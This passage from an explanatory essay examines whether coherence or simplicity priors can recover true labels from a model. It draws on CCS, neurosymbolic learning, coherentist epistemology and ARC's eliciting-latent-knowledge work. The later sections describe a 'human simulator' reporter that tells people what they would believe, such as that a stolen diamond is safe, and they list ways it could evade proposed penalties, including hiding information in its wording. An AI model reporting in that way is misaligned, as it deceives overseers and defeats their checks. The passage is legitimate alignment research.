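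When topics are unrelated, the numbers of remaining labelings multiply. Two buildings leave 10 × 10 = 100 labelings and twenty buildings leave 10^20, because the height of one implies nothing about the height of another. Logical constraints remove only contradictory labelings, so every labeling that is false but consistent remains.

Hänni gives a counterexample of the same kind for a different concept. Suppose we want to find how much a model values various outcomes by having it consider lotteries. The value of a lottery should be the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

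u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p · u(A) + (1 − p) · u(B)

As Hänni points out, the expectation of any random variable satisfies this equation. If the prizes are baskets of fruit, the expected number of apples satisfies it, and so does the expected weight of the basket. Adding more lotteries doesn't rule out any of these quantities, because they all satisfy the equation for every lottery. Hänni suggests using prompts or further training to make the model's preferences more salient. Salience would then single out the preferences, which the relations can't do.

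Others have concluded that coherence isn't enough to identify beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that, for conceptual reasons, CCS is unlikely to find language models' beliefs even if they have them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes coherence as one of four criteria, alongside accuracy, uniformity and use. Checking accuracy again requires some known facts.

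### When constraints leave one answer

In some problems, constraints do determine the answer. Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network might be given pairs of handwritten digits along with their sums and have to identify each digit. Researchers call a wrong assignment that satisfies all the rules a reasoning shortcut.

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, prove that such a task is learnable if and only if exactly one assignment satisfies the constraints. They assume that the network already groups images of the same digit together and only needs to learn which digit each group represents. Addition then has a unique solution, because two digits that sum to 0 must both be zeros, a digit that sums to 1 with a zero must be a one, and so on. But if the training data give only whether two binary digits differ,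 the network can make the same flip as before, swapping 0 and 1 throughout, without any error.

Combining constraints can remove the ambiguity. He and Li gave a network the sum of two digits modulo 3 (the remainder after division by 3) and modulo 4. Neither constraint determines the digits alone, but together they have a unique solution. Sums modulo 2 and modulo 3 still leave eight of the ten digits undetermined, because pairs such as 0 and 6 have the same remainders.

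These results support the hope that enough constraints can single out the truth, but the constraints include observed facts. The sum of two digits is effectively a label on a compound statement about them. For A, B and C, this would be like learning that exactly two are true, which cuts the eight possible worlds to three. The rules of logic hold in all eight worlds, so they can't rule any of them out.

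Even with observed facts, it is hard to tell in advance whether the constraints are sufficient. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies cases where each group must get a different name. In one example, four groups have the names 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the constraints require the names of the first and last groups to sum to 3 and the names of the middle two to sum to 3. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints, including one that only swaps 1 and 2.

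Ruling out swaps like this doesn't guarantee a unique solution, as a second example shows. Three groups have the names 0, 1 and 2, and each group's name must be one more than the previous group's, with 0 following 2. No swap of two names preserves these constraints, but replacing (0, 1, 2) with (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1) does. This ambiguity remains even though the constraints link all three groups. Takemura and colleagues leave open what general condition would guarantee a unique solution.

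They also prove that deciding whether the solution is unique is coNP-complete, and so as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. Counting the alternatives is #P-complete, as hard as counting the ways to make a formula true. No known method does either efficiently in every case.

If several assignments remain, labels can distinguish them. Takemura and colleagues show that when each label has r possible values, choosing among k + 1 candidates takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. In the four-group example this bound is two, and two labels are enough. True and false labels have r = 2, so eight possible worlds require at least three labels, one for each of A, B and C, and full logic doesn't reduce the number of labels needed for independent statements.

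More data of the same kind won't necessarily help either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that shortcuts can remain even with correct and complete rules, perfect labels and unlimited examples. In its driving example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time it should, so no example reveals the error. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

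### A theorem for similar inputs

The strongest positive result uses a constraint of another kind, that similar inputs should get the same label. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, study classifiers that learn from unlabeled examples. For each input they define a set of allowed alterations, such as slightly changed versions of an image. Two inputs are neighbors if some altered version of one is also an altered version of the other. Their theorem rests on two main assumptions:

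- *Expansion.* Take any group of inputs that makes up at most half of a true class. The group and its neighbors in the class must have at least c times the group's probability, for some c greater than 1, or else cover the whole class.
- *Separation.* The correct label changes under an allowed alteration for at most a small fraction μ of inputs.

The classifier G minimizes R(G), the fraction of inputs whose label changes under some allowed alteration. Giving every input the same label would make R(G) zero, so each label must also have a share of the inputs greater than max{2/(c − 1), 2} · R(G). The theorem states that if the smallest true class has a share greater than max{2/(c − 1), 2} · μ, any classifier that minimizes the objective has an error of at most

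max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ

after the best possible renaming of the classes. With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.01, for example, the smallest class must contain more than 4% of the inputs, and the error is at most 3%.

The argument is simplest when μ = 0. The true classifier then has R = 0, so the best classifier also has R = 0. Suppose it splits a true class between two or more labels. At least one of the parts contains no more than half the class, so by expansion it has neighbors elsewhere in the class. Those neighbors have a different label, but they share an altered version with inputs inside the part. The classifier can't give that version both labels, so R > 0, a contradiction. Each true class therefore gets a single label. Since every label must appear, the labels and classes match one to one.

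The theorem doesn't determine which label belongs to which class, so with only the classes "true" and "false", all the labels could be flipped. Apart from that, the theorem is close to what a coherence objective needs, because it guarantees that every best labeling is nearly correct rather than just allowing the correct one.

A second theorem starts from imperfect labels and so also recovers the names. The starting labels must be wrong on less than a third of each class, and expansion must hold with c greater than 3 for groups no larger than the mistakes in a class. A classifier that balances agreement with these labels against consistency under alterations then has an error of at most

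2/(c − 1) · (starting error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

With c = 6 and μ = 0, a starting error of 10% falls to at most 4%. Each group of mistakes is outweighed by its correctly labeled neighbors, so the classifier does better overall by correcting the mistakes.

Wei and colleagues argue that expansion is realistic for images, and support this with experiments on generated images. Statements are a harder case. An obvious way to alter a statement without changing its truth value is to paraphrase it, but no series of paraphrases leads from "cats are mammals" to "grass is green". The true statements on one topic may therefore have no neighbors among the true statements on another. If so, adding neighbors to the true statements on one topic doesn't enlarge the group, so c is 1 and expansion fails.

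Suppose there are k unrelated topics, each with one connected group of true statements and one of false statements. A classifier can reverse its labels on any topic while keeping R at zero. Even if the two groups on each topic must get opposite labels, 2^k labelings tie for the best score, which matches the counts for logical constraints.

Allowing larger alterations would connect more statements, but it would soon violate separation. Even a small change to the text can make a true statement false, such as replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in "Paris is the capital of France". Measuring similarity in a model's activations instead of in the text may work better. If true statements on every topic formed one connected region there, well separated from the false ones, the theorem could apply. This would have to be tested empirically on the model, as would He and Li's assumption that inputs already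 group by concept.

Isolated topics also limit the second theorem. It can correct scattered mistakes, because most of their neighbors have the right label. But if people share a misconception about a whole topic, the starting labels may be wrong throughout an isolated group, leaving no correctly labeled neighbors to outweigh them.

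## When agreement among reports raises the probability that they are true

Philosophers met the problem of rival coherent labelings in a different form. Coherentists hold that a person's beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a notorious reply, the alternative systems objection. According to this objection, any coherent system of beliefs could have rivals that are equally coherent but contradict it. If coherence were enough, people would be justified in believing any of them, so coherence can't indicate truth. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a good novel may be more coherent than reality.

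Most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that come fairly directly from experience, such as perceptions and memories. These work like reports from witnesses. Nobody has testified to the events of a novel, so its coherence is no evidence that they happened. The question then becomes when coherence among reports makes them more likely to be true, which probability theory can answer.

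### Witnesses whom nobody would trust alone

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the standard example in 1946, that of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may be weak evidence, and the story may be improbable to begin with. But a false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several false witnesses are unlikely to choose the same one. The best explanation of the agreement is therefore that the witnesses are telling the truth.

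Lewis's argument is weaker for a single true-or-false label, because two labelers who are both wrong always agree. If two labelers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree on the wrong label for 4% of statements. With 100 equally likely wrong answers, they would agree on a wrong one only 0.04% of the time. Independent agreement on a long list of labels is stronger evidence, because there are many possible lists.

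### More coherent but less probable

Coherence is *truth-conducive* if a more coherent set of claims is always more likely to be true as a whole. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence is not truth-conducive. In their example, a detective has good evidence that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding this belief makes the set more coherent, because it explains the conflict, but the set is now less likely to be entirely true, because it contains an extra claim that could be false.

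Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replied that people want true beliefs, which doesn't require their whole system to be true. Each belief can be more likely to be true even when it is less likely that all of them are.

A second reply is that Klein and Warfield left out some of the evidence. The detective has a report of each claim, so the relevant probability is that the claims are all true *given that the sources reported them*. This probability can rise when the set grows, because each new claim comes with a new report.

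### The witness model

Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, give a formula for the probability that the reports are true. There are n propositions, and a different source reports on each. A source reports its proposition with probability p if the proposition is true and q if it is false. All sources have the same p and q, with p > q > 0.

The sources are also independent. Once we know whether a proposition is true, the chance that its source reports it doesn't depend on any other fact or any other report. This excludes witnesses who confer with each other and witnesses who all saw the same thing and inferred the rest. If three people saw only that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, and two of them guessed from this that the weapon was a kitchen knife and that the butler had a motive, their reports fit together but rest on one observation.

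Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the propositions are false. If i are false, all n reports arrive with probability pⁿ⁻ⁱqⁱ. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that every proposition is true:

P(all true, given all n reports) = a₀pⁿ / (a₀pⁿ + a₁pⁿ⁻¹q + … + aₙqⁿ)

Dividing the top and bottom by pⁿ, and writing x for q/p, gives

P(all true, given all n reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

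The ratio x is small for reliable sources and equals 1 for sources that are no better than chance.

Suppose that there are three reports and a 10% chance beforehand that all three propositions are true, so a₀ = 0.1. In one case the propositions are equivalent, so they are either all true or all false, and (a₁, a₂, a₃) = (0, 0, 0.9). In the other they fit together loosely, and (a₁, a₂, a₃) = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). With x = 0.2, the formula gives

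0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008) ≈ 0.93 for the equivalent propositions, and

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.008) ≈ 0.57 for the loose ones.

The difference arises because a false but equivalent story needs three false reports, while a loose story can fail through just one.

| x | Equivalent propositions | Loosely related propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no false reports) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
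| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 1 (no better than chance) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The equivalent case also supports Lewis's picture. With x = 0.2, one report raises the probability from 10% to only 36%, but a second raises it to 74% and a third to 93%.

The bottom row settles a dispute between Lewis and Laurence BonJour, a later coherentist, in Lewis's favor. Lewis thought that each report needed some credibility of its own, while BonJour thought that agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility even if no witness had any to start with. If a single report leaves the probability of its proposition unchanged, its source must be equally likely to make the report whether the proposition is true or false. Then x = 1, the denominator is the sum of all the aᵢ, which is 1, and the probability stays at a₀. Olsson proves this for two independent reports, however well their contents fit together.

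The model also shows how Klein and Warfield's argument can fail. The encyclopedia restates the argument with reports about a pet named Tweety. One source says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety can't fly, which is an odd combination. A third says that Tweety is a penguin, which would explain the combination. Suppose that 1,000 pets include 10 penguins, 5 other flightless birds, 490 flying birds, 490 flightless animals that aren't birds, and 5 bats. Before any reports, "flightless bird" has a probability of 1.5% and "penguin" has a probability of 1%. With x = 0.2, the first two reports raise "flightless bird" to about 7%, but all three raise "penguin" to about 20%, so the larger set is now more probable as well as more coherent.

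The three reports make the labeling in which they are all true much more probable, but at 20% it is still less probable than two others. Tweety is a flying bird with a probability of 39%, and a flightless animal that is not a bird with the same probability. A second independent report that Tweety is a penguin would raise the 20% to 55%, making that labeling the most probable. Agreement can therefore raise the probability of a true labeling without making it uniquely preferred.

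### Why no single coherence score works

In these examples the more coherent set gained more, but no general rule of this kind holds. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that four plausible assumptions are inconsistent:

- Coherence is a property of whole sets of propositions, which may be of any size.
- For any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
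- The ranking depends only on the probabilities of the propositions before any reports.
- Other things being equal, the more coherent set is more probable once the reports are in.

"Other things" here means the reliability of the sources and a₀. The proof compares two sets of three propositions. For the first set, (a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃) is (0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.55), and for the second it is (0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.05). With fairly reliable sources (x = 0.1), the second set is more probable after the reports (0.65 against 0.61). With less reliable sources (x = 0.5), the first set is more probable (0.17 against 0.15).

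Reliable sources rarely make two mistakes, so a₁, the chance that exactly one proposition is false, matters most. It is lower for the second set, which makes that set more probable. When mistakes are common, the second set's high chance of exactly two false propositions matters more and makes that set less probable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable at some level of reliability. With only two propositions and a fixed a₀, this reversal can't happen.

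Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, objects that a measure could escape by ranking the two sets as equally coherent. He proves a different result for the simplest kind of agreement, two witnesses who report the same proposition H. Each witness is fully reliable with probability r. Otherwise, the witness is useless and reports H with probability h, the prior probability of H, whether or not H is true. After both reports, the probability of H is

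(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

A story with a lower prior can end up more probable here, because two useless witnesses are unlikely to come up with the same improbable story. If r = 0.5, two reports raise a story with a prior of 10% to 93%, and one with a prior of 30% to 89%. If r = 0.05, the same stories reach only 21% and 37%, so the one with the lower prior remains less probable.

Any measure of coherence that depends only on the contents of the reports must score these two cases without using r. One well-known measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two identical claims this is h/h² = 1/h, so the 10% story scores 10 and the 30% story about 3.3. That ranking is right when r = 0.5 and wrong when r = 0.05. Another measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is.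 Every case of full agreement then scores 1, which avoids the error but doesn't show which story is more probable. Olsson proves that every measure has one of these two faults. His theorem holds r fixed but lets the prior vary, whereas Bovens and Hartmann's also holds a₀ fixed.

The right trade-off between a labeling's coherence and other evidence depends on how often the source errs, so a score that leaves out the error rate can't always rank labelings by their probability.

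### Replies to the impossibility results

Bovens and Hartmann give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. They divide the probability of a set after the reports by the probability it would have if its propositions were equivalent, with a₀ unchanged. In the three-report example, this ratio is 0.57/0.93, or about 0.61, for the loosely related propositions. One set counts as more coherent than another only if its ratio is at least as high at every level of reliability. Under this definition, greater coherence goes with higher probability when a₀ and the reliability are the same, but many pairs of sets cannot be ranked.

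Others dispute what should be held fixed. In *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, Schupbach (2007) argues that other plausible choices avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result. Michael Huemer suggests also holding each claim's prior probability fixed. One risk, according to the encyclopedia, is that adding such conditions could eventually make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

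A more modest defense is that coherence may be a useful but fallible sign of truth. *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (Angere 2007) finds this to be so for several proposed measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, greater coherence went with higher probability in most cases in Angere's computer simulations, for almost all the established measures. This could justify using coherence as a rule of thumb, but the result depends on which cases the simulations include, and a search for the highest coherence score may find the exceptions.

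Huemer once argued against coherentism on the same grounds as Olsson. His main reply to that argument, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (a summary of his 2011 paper), is that the usual definition of independence is too strict. He argues that coherentism requires only that, once one witness has asserted a claim, the other is more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false.

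Suppose that a claim has a 50% probability of being true, and that each of two witnesses asserts it half the time whether or not it is true. One report alone then leaves the probability at 50%. If the claim is false, the witnesses report independently, so both assert it 25% of the time. If it is true, their reports tend to match: both assert it 40% of the time and both stay silent 40% of the time. When both assert it, its probability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.25), or about 62%. Agreement therefore raises the probability of the claim even though neither report does so alone, as BonJour hoped.

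However, the probability is also 62% when both witnesses stay silent. Huemer proves that his weaker condition always has some such effect if each report is worthless alone. To avoid this, he redefines "worthless alone" to mean that a claim becomes no more probable when one witness asserts it and the other doesn't. But then hearing one witness assert the claim, before knowing what the other will say, raises its probability because the other may confirm it. Each report therefore has some credibility in Lewis's sense.

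*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the results about worthless witnesses also don't apply when their testimonies agree even on incidental details.

Huemer also denies that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. A claim gets more support from two independent witnesses than from one witness who asserts it twice, even though the content is identical.

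### Whether one model's labels can be independent reports

The clearest positive results require each report to have some credibility of its own and the sources to make their errors independently. Language models often meet the first condition. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, models asked directly did better than chance on average. This is enough to favor the truth over its flip, which coherence alone may not do. But a model that does better than chance on average can still be usually wrong on some topics. If it were twice as likely to report a claim when the claim was false as when it was true (x = 2), three independent reports would lower the claim's probability from 10% to about 1.4%.

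The second condition is harder to meet because one model produces all the labels. Asking it the same question repeatedly is like hearing one witness repeat a story. This can average out random errors, but it can't correct one the model makes every time.

Labels on different statements can share an error too. In the vault example, a model that relies on the camera after a theft will mislabel the statements about the diamond and the thief for the same reason. The two labels agree, but together they are no stronger evidence than one report, as with the witnesses who had all seen only the butler's jacket.

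Even a small chance that reports share a source can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose that twenty labelers, each 80% accurate, all call a statement true, and that it was as likely as not to be true beforehand. If their errors are independent, the odds that it is true are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. If there is instead a 10% chance that all twenty labels are copies of a single label, the probability that the statement is true is only 82%. Twenty independent labelers of this accuracy would all be right only about 1% of the time, so their complete agreement is probably the result of copying.

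A search for coherent labels creates a further dependence, because it changes labels to make them agree. The coherence of the final labels is therefore not evidence in the way that agreement among witnesses is. Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable witnesses could serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement". It is better to treat the model's initial answers as the reports, and the search as a way of finding the labeling that best accounts for them. The calculation about Tweety did this, but it assumed that the initial errors were independent.

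Reports don't have to be completely independent. Olsson notes that a slight influence of one report on another weakens the effect of coherence without removing it. Using several models might help, though less if their training documents share the same mistakes. With a single model, a more realistic aim is Huemer's weaker condition, which would require the model's correct labels to support each other more strongly than its incorrect ones do. A model whose errors are random would probably meet this condition, but one that consistently applies a misconception might not.

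## Whether honest answering is simpler than predicting human answers

Where human beliefs are coherent, a consistency requirement alone can't rule out the labeling "whatever a human would say". Adding a preference for simpler rules might rule it out, if the rule that produces the true labels is shorter than the rule that produces the human ones.

A *simplicity prior* assigns a probability of about 2^(−K) to a rule that takes K bits to describe. Each extra bit halves the probability, so if two rules fit the data equally well, one that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more probable. Here the rules are the two reporters from the vault example, the direct translator, which reports what the AI has inferred, and the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

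### Which reporter is shorter

Christiano and colleagues begin with a reason to hope that the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator needs a model of everything people believe and how they reason from it, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary that gives the form each human concept takes inside the AI. A dictionary for a single kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, would be shorter still.

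But the human model has a fixed size, while the dictionary can grow with the AI. Suppose an AI reasons in terms of low-level physics and someone asks how many people are in a room. Each layer between the AI's concepts and the human ones, such as fields, atoms, molecules and solid objects, may make the translation longer. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic, but they think translation may already be complex for existing neural networks.

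A more precise case uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The AI models every cell. The humans see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and think in terms of objects, such as one that has five cells and moves diagonally. To answer questions about an object, the translator needs the object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules people use to predict how objects move and collide, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator can be shorter.

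The simulator has a further advantage if the AI already models people. An AI that predicts the world well enough will also predict what people say about the world, so the simulator only has to find and repeat that prediction. Christiano and colleagues still concentrate on simulators that model people from scratch. A fix that only stops a reporter from reusing the AI's model of people would not rule out those simulators.

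### Making honest answering pay for itself

Earlier in 2021, Paul Christiano had proposed a way to cancel the advantage of reuse. In his illustration, the AI's world model is N bits long, where N is about a trillion. The translator adds 10,000 bits because it has to encode the meaning of natural language. The simulator adds only 1,000 because it points to the place in the world model where the human's answer appears. The simulator is therefore 9,000 bits shorter in total, and a plain simplicity prior makes it 2^9,000 times more probable.

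Christiano's idea starts from a redundancy in the longer total. An honest AI describes language twice, once in its translator and once in its model of the people who speak it. If the description of language came first, it could help to specify the people, and the translator would "pay for itself". He therefore replaces the plain prior with a procedure in two stages:

1. Choose two answering components, or *heads*, along with part of the world model. Leave out the facts about how people answer questions.
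2. Choose the rest of the world model at random. Repeat this until the two heads give the same answers on a set of training questions that people answered correctly.

Let a be the outcome of the first stage and b the outcome of the second. Discarding every b that makes the heads disagree raises the probability of those that remain:

P(a, b) = P(a) · P(b given a) / P(agreement given a)

The pair takes as many bits to specify as before, minus log₂(1/P(agreement given a)). Suppose there are eight equally likely models of a human, and only one of them uses language the way the translator does. If one head is the translator and the other is the simulator, they agree with each other only under that model. The procedure discards the other seven, so the correct model's probability rises from 1/8 to 1, a reduction of three bits. Two copies of the simulator would agree under all eight models, so there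 would be no reduction.

In Christiano's illustration, the first stage costs N/2 + 11,000 bits for half of the world model and both heads. The second stage costs N/2 bits. If only one in 2^10,000 human models would make the heads agree, the refund is 10,000 bits and the total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + N/2 − 10,000 = N + 1,000

which equals the cost of the simulator alone.

This result requires training questions varied enough that agreement on them determines correct language use, so that the refund recovers all 10,000 bits of the translator. If agreement determined only 6,000 bits, the honest total would be N + 5,000, and the simulator's total would still be 4,000 bits lower. The result also assumes that randomly chosen human models are no more likely to use language correctly than randomly chosen translators. If they are more likely to, agreement is less surprising and the refund is smaller.

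Requiring agreement can't save much more description length than the translator itself takes, because one way to get agreement is to put a copy of the translator inside the human model. At this stage, honest answering is therefore at best about as simple as predicting human answers.

Coherence works differently here than in CCS or a set of logical constraints. The simulator agrees perfectly with itself, so requiring agreement doesn't eliminate it. Agreement counts only to the extent that it would have been unlikely by chance, which is also why independent witnesses who tell the same story are convincing.

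### Breaking the tie

To favor the translator outright, Christiano adds a second, more careful way of producing labels. The ordinary process asks a person, while the careful one combines camera footage, many people's answers and help from AI systems. A small dataset contains only questions that the ordinary process answers correctly, and the two heads must agree on those. A larger dataset also includes some questions where the careful process has shown the ordinary answer to be wrong, and the first head must fit all of it.

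This rules out a first head that simulates the ordinary process, but not one that simulates the careful process. Christiano supposes that such a simulator takes 2,000 bits. The possible pairs then compare as follows.

| First head, which gives the answers | Second head | Bits for both heads | Refund | Total beyond N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| translator | ordinary simulator | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
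| translator | careful simulator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| translator | translator | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| careful simulator | ordinary simulator | at least 2,000 | less than 1,000 | more than 1,000 |
| careful simulator | careful simulator | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| careful simulator | translator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The first row has the lowest total, so the preferred first head is honest. The fourth row contains the most doubtful assumption, that the two simulators agree on the small dataset with probability greater than 2^(−1,000). If their agreement were less likely than that, the careful simulator could get a larger deduction and have the lowest total. Christiano calls the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

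The labels also have to be nearly free of mistakes that the AI could predict. The simulator reproduces such mistakes and the translator doesn't, so each one counts against the translator. If each one reduced the translator's lead by ten bits, a hundred would cancel a lead of 1,000 bits. Mistakes that the AI can't detect don't count against the translator. If neither the labelers nor the AI detects a chair hidden behind a table, the simulator and the translator will both miscount the chairs.

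Christiano and colleagues suggest that a bias toward honesty would make the remaining label errors manageable. If a few labels tip the result toward the simulator, they should have an unusually large influence on the reporter's behavior, so developers could look for those labels and recheck or discard them.

### Attacks on the bit accounting

Evan Hubinger worked through the proposal with Christiano and described the results in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He uses a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender proposes a prior under which an honest model should do at least as well as the simulator, and the attacker looks for a dishonest model that scores higher. Both consider only models that fit the training data perfectly.

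He first asks whether a plain simplicity prior is enough. It might be, because a world model that contains people contains a lot of information about language, which the translator could reuse. But if the AI models people as networks of neurons, the meanings of words may be hard to extract. If it models them at a higher level, their use of language may be mixed with their biases, and a translator that reused it would copy their mistakes too.

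The first of several problems with Christiano's two-stage prior is that the honest model has to put the facts about people, and only those, in the second stage. If the prior penalizes dividing the world model this way, the honest model no longer ties with the model that predicts human answers. Hubinger suggests using networks that can grow to any size, penalized in proportion to their size, so that an uneven division adds no extra penalty.

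A more serious problem is that a dishonest model can reduce its measured complexity in the same way. The second head can test any property of the second stage instead of answering questions, as long as the description of the test counts toward the model's complexity. For example, a simulator could require its world model to be logically consistent. A random world model is unlikely to meet that requirement, so the reduction would be large.

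The honest model's description can require both consistency and agreement, but it may not save the full number of bits for each. Suppose consistency alone determines 4,000 of the 10,000 bits about language. Both models save those 4,000 bits, and agreement saves the honest model only 6,000 more. Describing its translator still takes 10,000 bits, so its total description is 4,000 bits longer than the other model's. Hubinger suggests fixing this by applying the conditions in several rounds, with consistency first, so that the description of the translator could make use of it.

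A simulator could offset even more of its complexity by using the training data. It could require its world model to predict one part of every training input from the rest, such as the end of each video from its beginning. Almost no world model passes this test, and one that does probably already contains most of what there is to know about language. For such a model, requiring the heads to agree adds almost no further constraint.

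Hubinger tries to prevent this by testing the condition on every possible input instead of only the training data. No test then refers to the data, so a dishonest model has to describe for itself which inputs are realistic, and that may take as many bits as the world model. But people can't answer every possible question correctly, so the two heads should have to agree only on questions that people ought to understand. Two further attacks apply to this version:

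- *Avoided events.* An attacker can alter the human model so that people never do things that are hard to describe. Hubinger's example is living for a million years, which never happens in the training data. This attack probably works against the original proposal too, but it is stronger here. Hubinger offers a revised procedure that gives the honest model a factor-of-two advantage against it, which may not be enough.
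- *"Rocks for brains".* If the people in the human model understand nothing, there are no questions they ought to understand, so the heads never have to agree. Suppose that such a person takes 50 bits to describe. Then at least one in 2^50 human models meets the condition, so the refund is at most 50 bits, however long the translator is.

Hubinger considers the second problem basically fatal to this version, just as the refund for predicting the data is probably fatal to the original. He suggests replacing "questions that people ought to understand" with a class of basic facts whose definition doesn't mention people, and he thinks such a definition may not be hard to find. He doesn't give one, so neither version establishes that the honest model is preferred.

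One commenter on Hubinger's post objects that many questions have no unique honest answer. To choose among the true things one could say, a model has to know what the questioner cares about, which is close to predicting a person. This objection is weaker for true-or-false labels, because each statement in the set has only one right label.

### Other penalties and how a simulator could avoid them

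Christiano and colleagues also look for penalties based on something other than length. Developers would add such a penalty, called a regularizer, to the reporter's training loss. If two reporters answered the training questions perfectly, training would then favor the one with the lower penalty.

One option is to penalize computation. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out everything a person would infer from the video, while the translator can look up a conclusion the AI has already reached. In a very large AI, though, looking up a conclusion may involve many parts of the network, while reasoning like a person takes no more computation than in a smaller one. Training questions that require very hard inferences would increase the simulator's computation, but only if the translator could answer them. Neither could decode an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and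 colleagues regard this counterexample as weaker than their others and leave open whether a clever choice of questions could overcome it.

Another option is to penalize a reporter for using results that the AI computes late. The AI must work out that a thief takes the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter should be able to answer earlier than one that predicts human answers. But suppose the thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond permanently, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the AI can tell what people will believe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers as soon as the AI has worked out either one would be faster than an honest reporter, and it would say the diamond is safe.

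The proposals submitted to the Alignment Research Center extend this list. The center's review gives a counterexample for each of the main families.

| Proposal | Why it might favor the translator | How a simulator could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the AI's internal state | The simulator gives the same answers in any two worlds with identical footage | It uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among the worlds a person would think possible |
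| Reward answers that help a second AI with a task | True answers carry useful information | It hides information in its wording, or in answers that nobody can check |
| Penalize reporters that would help to predict people | The simulator contains a model of people | It uses a scrambled version of that model, which is hard to adapt to other tasks |
| Limit how much of the internal state the reporter reads | The simulator has to find out what people will see | Sometimes fewer parts are enough to determine what people will believe than what is true |
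| Train reporters for a series of stronger AIs, with small changes between them | The first may be honest, and small changes may keep it so | When an AI acquires a new way of predicting, simulating people may be the simpler addition |

Another family of proposals requires the reporter's answers to change gradually. In one example, a thief makes a series of attempts, raising a screen in front of the camera in half the time on each one, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of the video. What happens to the diamond is almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, so the translator's answers barely change, but the simulator's answers change abruptly because people can no longer see the screen going up. It is hard, however, to define a small change in the world using only the AI's internal state. If the AI stores its conclusions as sentences, adding "not" changes the state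 slightly but greatly changes what it represents, so honest answers would also change abruptly.

Several entrants proposed training many reporters and keeping the ones that agree with the rest. This applies a coherence objective to whole reporters, and the review rejects it for a reason that also applies to labelings. If training tends to produce human simulators, most of the reporters will simulate the same people, so their errors won't be independent and agreement will favor them.

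The center gave 32 prizes, but a prize meant only that a proposal survived the counterexamples known beforehand. Most of the new counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating. They show that a penalty can fail in the worst case, but give no evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

### The impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues describe training with a *causal influence diagram* instead of measuring simplicity. The diagram is a network of arrows between variables, with special nodes for an AI system's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the system has the variable's value when it decides.

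In their weather example, sunshine influences measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The system sees these measurements and answers a question. The reward can depend on the answer and the measurements but not directly on sunshine, because the developers can't observe it. They can therefore correct the system directly about the recorded temperature, but not about whether the sun was shining.

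The diagram makes the earlier distinction between truthful and honest answers exact. If Y is the variable in question and o is what the system observes, the answer y is truthful if Y = y, and honest if the system's own probabilities satisfy

P_system(Y = y given o) ≥ P_system(Y = y′ given o), for every value y′

An honest answer can be wrong because of poor information or a poor model. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake that nobody in the same position could have avoided. A referee who wrongly believes that perfectly accurate linesmen have taken bribes will also make honest mistakes, even though the information needed to avoid them was available.

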